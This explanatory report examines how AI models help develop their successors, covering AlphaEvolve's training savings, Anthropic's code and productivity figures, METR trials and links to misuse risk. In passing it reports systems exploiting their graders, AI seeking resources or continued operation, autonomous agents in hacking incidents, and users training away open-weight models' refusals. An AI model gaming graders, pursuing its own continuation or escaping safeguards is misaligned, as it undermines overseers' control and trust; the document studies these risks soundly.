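# How AI models help build their successors, and how the gains reach dangerous uses

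## How one model can help make the next, and how that can lead to harm

AI companies now use their existing models to build new ones. The models write software, run experiments, produce and grade training material, and look for ways to get more work out of the same computers. A model's successor is any later, more capable model whose development used it, even if a different company made the later one. Concern about this practice rests on two claims. The first is that a model makes its successor arrive significantly sooner or turn out significantly better. The second is that a more capable model is also more useful for doing harm, such as breaking into computer networks or working with dangerous pathogens. Either claim could be true without the other. A company might get a great deal of help from its models and end up with a successor that is better mainly at proving theorems. A model might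 also become much better at hacking simply because its developer spent more on training it.

The British mathematician I. J. Good described this idea in 1965, decades before any system could attempt it. He argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such tasks could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

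Good started from a machine that already outdoes its designers, and nobody claims to have one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from the company that makes the Claude models, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and says that the company is not there yet. Published research mostly sits well short of it too. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers partly by who checks each improvement. In nearly all of them an automatic signal, such as a set of software tests, scores the change, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. (What companies do in private may be further along, and a survey of papers would miss it.)

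### How developers make a model, and where an older one can help

In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds text and computer code to a very large neural network and adjusts its parameters, the network's internal numbers, until the network predicts well what comes next. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks, so the developer fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour, such as good answers to questions. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that runs tests on the model's code, or another model. Finally, the developer evaluates the model to find out what it can do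 and whether it is safe to release. In practice the stages overlap, and developers do a good deal of research alongside them, because trying an idea on a small model costs much less than discovering its faults in a full training run.

An existing model can do work at each of these stages. It can write the programs that prepare the training text, investigate why a run crashed, or carry out an experiment and tabulate the results. Anthropic divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up the computers, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting them, choosing what to try next). Anthropic says Claude already matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals.

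A model can also supply training data for its successor. It can write examples for fine-tuning, invent problems for reinforcement learning and grade the answers. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that models that "think" before they answer are already used to produce training data for the next generation. A model can often give a better answer by spending more computing power on a question, and its developer can then train the next model on that answer. This requires a way to tell which answers are better. According to Chen and colleagues, training on self-generated data works for code and mathematics, where a program can check the result, but degrades where nothing can. Systems that grade themselves tend to learn to exploit the grader.

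A model can also improve the hardware and software used to train its successors. If it finds a faster way to run a common calculation, or a better layout for part of a chip, the same budget buys more training, even if no researcher works any faster. Chen and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better algorithms, as a case in which the discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development.

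### From a stronger model to harm

The most direct route to harm is misuse, in which somebody uses the stronger model to do damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that the model may be working exactly as its makers intended, so making it more reliable or more obedient does not help. Preventing such misuse depends on the developer's safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, or restricting access.

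Those safeguards belong to one company's product, and the skills may spread beyond it. Competitors do their own research and catch up. Some use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so users can try to train away the models' refusals. Falling costs also make these skills available to more people. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has dropped by a factor of five to ten a year since 2023. On their more cautious assumption that computing costs fall fourfold each year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Research methods can spread as well as models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic,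 defending the company's decision to withhold details of what is speeding up its work. He said publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

The third possibility is that the system acts harmfully without being asked to, which does not require consciousness or hostility. Sienicki and Sienicki note that more resources or continued operation could help a system achieve many objectives, though whether a given system would seek either depends on how it was built and what constrains it. By November 2026 autonomous agents had already caused several high-profile hacking incidents (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Anthropic suggests that as models build their successors, the occasional misbehaviour seen today could compound, becoming more frequent and less well understood. This is still conjecture, and the process has hardly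 begun.

McCandlish writes that how quickly AI progress accelerates determines how quickly the risks increase. That is probably right if safeguards don't improve and the new abilities include dangerous ones. The pace alone doesn't establish either condition, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step on a path to catastrophe needs its own argument. For example, evidence that Claude makes an Anthropic engineer faster doesn't show that a novice could use it to make a weapon.

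### Speed-up, acceleration and uplift

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from treating different quantities as the same. Research speed-up is how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI help than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster models' capabilities improve than they did in an earlier baseline period. Misuse uplift is how much more harm a person could do with a model than with the other means they have, such as the internet.

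Suppose a researcher works forty hours a week and spends half of them writing code. A model arrives that makes the coding ten times faster. The twenty hours of coding shrink to two, the other twenty hours (reading, arguing, deciding what to try) stay as they were, and the week's work now takes twenty-two hours. The researcher is about 1.8 times faster, not ten times. Had the coding taken no time at all, the answer would still have been only two. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, then

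overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

and however large *s* grows, the result never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*). Anthropic says it has already met the effect: as Claude produced more code, the people who had to review it became the bottleneck.

Speeding up research work doesn't necessarily make models improve faster. A researcher who finishes the code by Tuesday may still have to wait until Friday for the chips to run the experiment, and ten finished experiments may yield one useful idea or none. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) separates the inputs to AI research (coding agents, data, human labour and computing power) from the process that uses them and from the outputs, which are better models. Research speed-up refers to the process, and acceleration refers to the outputs. The two can differ widely. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff with access to its most capable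 internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive on average. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, estimated that capability scores at the company were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Bottlenecks could explain the gap, and so could staff overrating the help they get.

Measuring misuse uplift requires another comparison, between what people can do with the model and what they can do without it. If novices score 80% on a test of laboratory knowledge with a search engine and 85% with a new model, the model has added only five percentage points. A model with a mediocre score can still give a lot of uplift if people would otherwise be stuck. Knowledge tests also don't show whether a person could carry out the laboratory work.

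### Gains between generations, and what caused them

METR's time-horizon series is the best-known measure of how much models improve from one generation to the next. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. It measures difficulty, and does not mean that the model works unattended for that long.

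According to Anthropic's summary of METR's measurements, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 tasks of about twelve hours a year after that. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the length of tasks models could complete had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Anthropic estimates that it has recently doubled about every four months. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), states that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

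The hours should not be taken too literally either. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people whose work set the times were new to the code, so someone who knew it would finish sooner. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared METR's figures with records that OpenAI and Google have released on work inside their own laboratories. At an 80% success rate, the METR chart gives about four hours for Mythos Preview. On real internal tasks, Naam gets about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward. The models and the mix of tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

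Each model in the series outscored the one before, but that doesn't establish that each model helped improve the next, because models were going to improve anyway. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by 3. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective computing power. These trends go back about a decade, to well before any model could do much for an AI researcher. Any help from an older model would mostly be part of the algorithmic factor, where it would be hard to separate from the work of thousands of people.

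Even if AI progress speeds up, AI help may not be the cause. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, dates a 90% acceleration in the best scores to April 2024, ten months before Anthropic first released Claude Code, its coding agent. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. It also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, and reasoning models again seemed to be the cause. The cause of the more recent speed-up at Anthropic is disputed. Naam reports an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, whereas METR judged that AI help probably accounted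 for most of it by October 2026.

Measuring how much a model helped build its successor requires knowing how the same work would have gone without it. The cleanest way to find out is to decide at random who gets the model. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took roughly 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8. (The match with the worked example above is a coincidence.) Because assignment was random, the difference is hard to attribute to better researchers or more money. But the pilot compares two models rather than comparing a model with unaided work, and a faster script doesn't necessarily lead to a better successor.

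It is getting harder to compare work done with AI to work done without it. METR's earlier trial, on data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down by 20%. METR began a second trial that August, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the researchers do not trust its result. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably removed many of the people AI helps most and so biased the estimated speedup downwards. Some of those who did take part ran several agents at once, so the researchers could no longer reliably tell how long a given task had taken.

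Asking people is easier, and companies often do it. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

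## AlphaEvolve: a Google system that sped up the training of Gemini

In May 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described AlphaEvolve, a system that uses the company's Gemini language models to improve computer programs. Google was already using several of the system's discoveries, one of which shortened Gemini's training by about 1%. The saving is small, but it comes from timing the new code against the old on the same job, which is firmer evidence than engineers' own estimates of how much faster they work.

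### How the search works

In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a person defines what counts as better, and the system looks for a way to achieve it. The person supplies a complete program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The person also writes an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and returns one or more scores.

AlphaEvolve then runs in a loop. It takes a program from its database of earlier attempts, adds a few others for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided, such as equations or a research paper. A Gemini model proposes an edit by specifying a passage of code and its replacement. AlphaEvolve makes the edit, runs the new program through the evaluator, and saves promising results in the database so that it can use them in later prompts.

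The paper illustrates this with a program that trains an image classifier. Because the neural network has only three blocks of layers, the model proposes adding more, and it also swaps the method for adjusting the parameters. The evaluator then has to train the altered classifier and measure how well it performs.

Google used two models for the proposals. Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly supplies many ideas, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies fewer but better ones. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the top scorers, so that the search is not limited to refining one approach. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on the same system, likens the process to natural selection, with the model's edits as mutations and the evaluator's score as fitness.

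Novikov's team also tested the system with parts removed. Results got worse when the model saw the same starting program every time instead of building on earlier successes. In the search for faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers), they also got worse when only a small language model made the proposals. A better Gemini should therefore make a better AlphaEvolve, whereas FunSearch, the laboratory's previous system of this kind, had gained nothing from larger models. But the team ran these comparisons on mathematical problems, so they don't show how much a stronger model would have improved the results on Google's own infrastructure.

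### Why it needs an automatic score

Language models propose a lot of code that is slow or wrong. AlphaEvolve can still succeed when most proposals are useless, because its evaluator catches the failures. A search may take thousands of proposals, too many for people to judge by hand, so the method suits problems where a computer can measure success, for example by timing how long a program takes to run. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that it can't handle tasks that require manual experiments. It also can't decide which line of research Google should pursue next year, since no program can score the answer.

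AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing evaluating each candidate. That is enough to train and test a small model, but not to train a full-sized Gemini.

A score can also be easy to compute and still miss what the user wants, so people have to work out what AlphaEvolve's automated search should look for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, found that experts spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and working out which scoring rules led to valid solutions.

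### The faster kernel

A kernel is a small program that performs one calculation efficiently on a particular kind of chip. Gemini trains on Google's own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and much of the training consists of multiplying large matrices. A kernel splits each multiplication into smaller blocks, called tiles. If the tiles are badly chosen, the chip spends too much time moving data. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and the calculations before and after. Engineers can search for good tiles whenever the shapes change, which interrupts research, or write a general rule for choosing them, which is hard to do well.

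The team used AlphaEvolve to search for a better rule. They collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, used half during the search, and kept the other half to check that the rule worked on shapes it had not been tuned for. The evaluator timed each candidate on real TPUs. Because the rule changed only how the kernel divided up the multiplication, a candidate could not run faster by computing something different.

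The winning rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule human experts had written, and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve found it in days of automated experiments, whereas kernel engineers had needed several months. The Gemini speedup did not come from AlphaEvolve's better-known discovery, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, which was the first improvement in 56 years.

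The two percentages fit together by Amdahl's law, with *p* as the kernel's original share of the training time and *s* as the number of times faster it became:

fraction of training time saved = *p* × (1 − 1/*s*)

If "23% faster" means 1.23 times as fast, the kernel's running time fell by 1 − 1/1.23, or about 18.7%. A 1% saving in total training time then implies that *p*, the kernel's original share, was about 5.3%. AlphaEvolve therefore cut the kernel's time from roughly 5.3 hours in every 100 hours of training to 4.3. If Google meant instead that the kernel's running time fell by 23%, its original share was about 4.3%. Rounding creates more uncertainty than the wording does, because a true saving anywhere between 0.5% and 1.5% would round to 1%, which would put the share between about 3% and 8%. Either way, the two figures are consistent with each other.

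Google put the rule into production, so a model family helped to train its own successor by a small but measurable amount. The comparison is between two rules for the same kernel, so more money or chips can't explain the gain, though they might explain a jump in benchmark scores. The comparison doesn't show whether the engineers would have found a similar rule with a few more months of work. If they would have, AlphaEvolve only made the saving arrive sooner and freed them for other jobs. Google also did the measuring, and people chose the kernel, gathered the data and set the target.

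A 1% cut in training time lets Google train about 1% more on the same budget. Genewein and colleagues roughly estimate that effective computing power grows tenfold each year. At that rate, a 1% gain takes about a day and a half.

### Data centres and chips

A second result affects all of Google's computing, including work unrelated to AI. Google's scheduling software, Borg, assigns each incoming job to a machine with enough free processor capacity and memory. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if half its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve used a simulator built from records of past workloads to search for a better way to rank the available machines for each job.

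The formula it found is short enough to explain. Let *c* be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* the fraction of its free memory. The score is

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the job goes to a high-scoring machine. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two are smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the formula favours machines where the job would use up both resources in proportion. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free scores −2.5, and afterwards still has the two in balance. A machine with 4 cores and 64 gigabytes free scores about −4.9, and would end up with 56 gigabytes of memory and only 2 cores to use it.

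The formula beat the existing one on recent workloads that the search had not used, and Google rolled it out everywhere. Measurements after the rollout showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. This is arguably better evidence than the kernel result, because Google checked the simulator's prediction against its working data centres. However, the paper does not estimate how much of the recovered capacity goes to AI.

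The chip result is weaker. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices. The chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and the change went into the design of an upcoming TPU. However, Novikov and colleagues report that software used later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so AlphaEvolve found it earlier but probably did not make the finished chip any better.

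AlphaEvolve also achieved a 32% speedup in a kernel for attention, the step in which a language model relates each part of a text to the others. The speedup applies to running a finished model on graphics processors, so it makes the model cheaper to use but doesn't directly shorten training.

### Can Google keep finding savings like these?

Each saving happens only once. Google can't install the same tiling rule twice, and the kernel now takes up less of the total training time. Using the estimate above, another 23% speed-up would save about 0.8% of the remaining training time, and even a kernel that took no time would save only about 4.4%. The easy gains may also come first. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, Alexander Novikov says that his team looks for critical pieces where a speed-up would have as much impact as possible, which implies that later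 pieces will tend to matter less. Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed evaluator "convergent", meaning that it settles towards a limit.

But a company like Google has many components and keeps changing them. New chips and model designs need new kernels, which the search can then improve. If each search takes days instead of months, improvements too small to justify an engineer's time also become worth pursuing. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the past decade's gains in algorithmic efficiency to many incremental changes that accumulate, with a smaller share from breakthroughs. Reaching their threefold yearly gain through 1% improvements alone would take about 110 of them a year, each cutting 1% from the time that remained after the others.

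Results from 2026 suggest that the approach carries over to other components, though they don't show anything like that rate. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the same loop to a type of encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. A programmer still first has to write task-specific instructions, provide the initial code and build an evaluator. Google also says that staff used a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, to look for ways to save memory in its data centres. According to InfoCom's *Η Google παρουσιάζει το νέο μοντέλο αιχμής, το Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company estimates that these could free more than 300 tebibytes, as much as 300 servers with one tebibyte each. Without a figure for Google's total memory, it is hard to compare this estimate with the earlier 0.7%.

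The objection is right about any single component. Whether the total gain keeps growing depends on how fast new targets appear and how much expert time each one takes to set up. The mathematicians' experience suggests that setup can take considerable time. Whether AI research as a whole has diminishing returns is a larger question.

### What Google says about building Gemini with AI

By late 2026 Google was making much broader claims. In a video released on 14 October, its co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting to enter a cycle of recursive self-improvement. Jawa Pos' *Sergey Brin Sebut AI Google Memasuki Fase Perbaikan Diri* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that Brin described researchers and models working side by side on the next model version. He saw signs of a faster pace in the smaller Flash models released before Argon. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI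 începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that a month earlier his colleague Logan Kilpatrick had also pointed to the release of new Gemini versions every few weeks. Frequent releases are weak evidence of faster progress, since a company can release models more often without improving them any faster.

Google DeepMind's own assessment that month, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), was less positive. Its headline findings include that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI had automated some components of the work while people remained involved.

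The Russian technology site iXBT gives the figures behind those findings in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but staff handed only 11.9% of code changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April, and a person reviewed every change before release. People still led in choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing training problems. Argon solved about half the tasks in an internal test.

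Google also tracked Gemini's progress on an index of 92 tests. Since 1 April 2026 the index had risen by 0.118 points a month, about 30% faster than the earlier rate of 0.091. The difference was not statistically significant, so it could be chance, but a real, modest acceleration would also be hard to detect in a few months of data. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power. The assessment drew on a survey of only 12 senior staff, who may see the work differently from the people doing most of the coding.

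The 75% figure is much higher than the one Google gave in 2024, but some of the difference may come from measuring a different group. On the earnings call for the third quarter of 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated over a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. That figure covered new code across the whole company, while the 75% figure covers production code at Google DeepMind. Neither percentage measures how much AI speeds up research, since people still have to check the code.

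The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that, on the third-quarter earnings call in late October 2026, Pichai said teams working on Chrome, advertising and search had used Argon to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors. He expected further acceleration over the next 12 months. These product teams' experience makes it more plausible that Argon helps the people who build Gemini, but it doesn't measure that help. More code also need not mean more useful software.

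The strongest claim came a month later from Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of Google DeepMind in August. He told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the capabilities of Google's models, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the October report, which attributed Argon's unusually good score to money and computing power. However, Google had released three more models (Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) by the time of the interview, so self-improvement may have become more important. Repeating the October measurements with the new models included would be a better test of his claim than the interview.

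## Claude at Anthropic: the company's own figures on code and experiments

Google's best evidence came from timing software before and after AlphaEvolve changed it. Anthropic's June 2026 essay, *When AI builds itself*, uses more varied measures: how much code Claude writes, how much faster staff think they work, and how well Claude runs and chooses experiments. The company collected the data itself, and for some measures Claude judged the results. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people interpret them. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the essay appeared days after the company confidentially filed for a stock market listing.

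### Claude's share of the code

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and the remaining code includes files that other software generates. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

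This percentage measures how much of the code Claude wrote, but not how much of the thinking it did. The code counts as Claude's whether an engineer dictates every detail of a program or gives Claude a vague goal and comes back two hours later. The figure also has little room left to rise, however much Claude improves.

Anthropic's other code measure is the number of lines merged per engineer per day. This stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 and climbed faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. The essay's introduction gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which doesn't quite match, since output was already rising in 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity rather than quality, but also says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines.

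Some of the new code is for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of labour.

The quality of the code is harder to judge. Many staff believe Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and is now about as good, but not all staff agree. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that the growth in AI-written code suggests the technology is helpful, but not that it is "a great leap".

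### What eight times the code implies

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that the eightfold increase probably means a research speed-up of more than 2. He treats research as a product of two ingredients, code and everything else (thinking, writing, running experiments, talking to colleagues). A standard economic formula, called Cobb-Douglas, combines them:

research output = (code)^*β* × (everything else)^(1 − *β*)

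Here *β* is the fraction of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. If code grows eightfold and everything else stays the same, research output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This is consistent with Amdahl's law, which assumes a fixed mix of work. Under that assumption, a researcher who spends half the week coding can never become more than twice as fast by speeding up the coding. Kwa's formula allows people to change the mix, for example by coding and testing five ideas instead of spending a day working out which one is best. He argues that the eightfold figure rules out a fixed mix, because researchers who could at most double their output would need only twice the code.

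How easily code can replace other work is still unknown. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, *σ*. At 0 the mix is fixed, at 1 the formula is Cobb-Douglas, and at higher values code replaces other work more easily. For each value, Kwa calculated what else must be true if researchers produce eight times the code:

| *σ* | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Research speed-up |
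|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2.0 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3.0 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The research speed-up hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers spend less time on it, so AI must have sped up coding enormously for them to produce eight times as much code. That frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, researchers spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller coding speed-up is enough for the same eightfold increase. Kwa considers the first row implausible because it would mean Anthropic's researchers now spend only 3.5% of their time coding.

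This stability is partly luck. Kwa shows that the result is least sensitive to *σ* when code has grown by a factor of about 7.4 (*e*²), which is close to 8. With twentyfold growth, the same equations would give a speed-up of about 4.5 at *σ* = 1 and 6.0 at *σ* = 2. The method will therefore become less informative if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

The result is much more sensitive to *β*. If researchers spent only a third of their time coding before AI, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives a speed-up of 2 (the cube root of 8). If they spent a quarter, it gives about 1.7. Kwa says he is substantially uncertain about this fraction, but he keeps it at one half throughout.

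Kwa also assumes at first that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before AI, which is probably the weakest part of his argument. AI may speed up routine code more than code where mistakes are costly. When he allows for that, the speed-up falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, the ten developers with suitable data wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. With 1.83 as a rough central estimate, the eightfold increase falls to 4.4-fold and the research speed-up to between 1.84 and 2.08.

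Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, to 5.8 times in the next quarter. Wordiness could explain the later growth only if newer models wrote much wordier code than the models they replaced, which is not what he hears from people who use them.

Staff may also be producing code of little value. Kwa has seen this at METR, where people have diagrammed every dependency in a project, or redone a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. His model assumes that researchers divide their time to get the most research done, but they may generate extra code because it is fun. Anthropic also employs people who work on products, and Kwa accepts that the research speed-up would be lower if the gains were mostly in non-research jobs.

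Kwa's colleague Nate Rush finds a speed-up of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measure. Rush says that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's basic formula then gives a speed-up of about 1.6. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5, and it could be higher if AI also helps with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times faster, his basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Anthropic could narrow the range by checking how much of its new code is useful and how its researchers spend their time.

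In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company still did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Kwa thinks the April statement is compatible with his estimate, because overall progress also depends on computing power, which coding agents don't increase. He cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, under which making researchers 2.8 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.8 times as fast. By the same rule, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the overall pace.

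### Staff estimates against measured speed

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees across its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce with no AI model. The median answer was about four times as much, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. The company still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

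METR's early-2025 trial is an important reason for caution. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and the researchers then randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Because the tasks were fixed, developers could not appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting one task into three.

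The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, released more than a year before Mythos Preview, and they knew their own projects unusually well. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed up the same developers. But the trial also showed that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. The developers thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, when it made them about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, their median estimate of 4 would fall to about 2.7. That would still be a considerable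 speed-up, though their error could easily be larger or smaller.

METR (2026) gives the raw results of the follow-up trial, in which 57 developers submitted over 800 tasks. AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers from the first study and by 4% for the 47 newcomers. Both confidence intervals include zero effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers.

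Besides the developers who refused to work without AI, METR lost many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. If developers leave out tasks like that, a trial will find a small average saving even if AI has changed their work a lot. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

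*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis of the data, estimates speed-ups of between 5% and 25% depending on the context, including 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI. All are far below Anthropic's fourfold estimate, but METR's trial studied a different group of people, mostly using older models, and it is least informative about the heaviest users of AI.

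In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful their work had become (value). The two can differ widely. Suppose somebody spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 0.9 + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9 weeks, even if the website hardly matters. Anthropic's median of 4 could come from projects like this. The company tried to exclude them by asking about projects that staff would have worked on even without AI, but METR suspects that people answering such surveys count the tasks they actually did.

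The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median reported increase in value was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. METR's own employees gave the lowest value estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

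The respondents were not a random sample either, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have had unusually strong views about AI. The survey still gives good reason to read Anthropic's fourfold figure as a claim about speed, and to think the value of the work rose by less. METR would like AI companies to ask both managers and the people doing the work about the value of that work.

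### Running experiments and choosing what to do next

Anthropic has also measured how often Claude succeeds in real Claude Code sessions. A Claude model reads each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one example Anthropic gives, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another, found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days.

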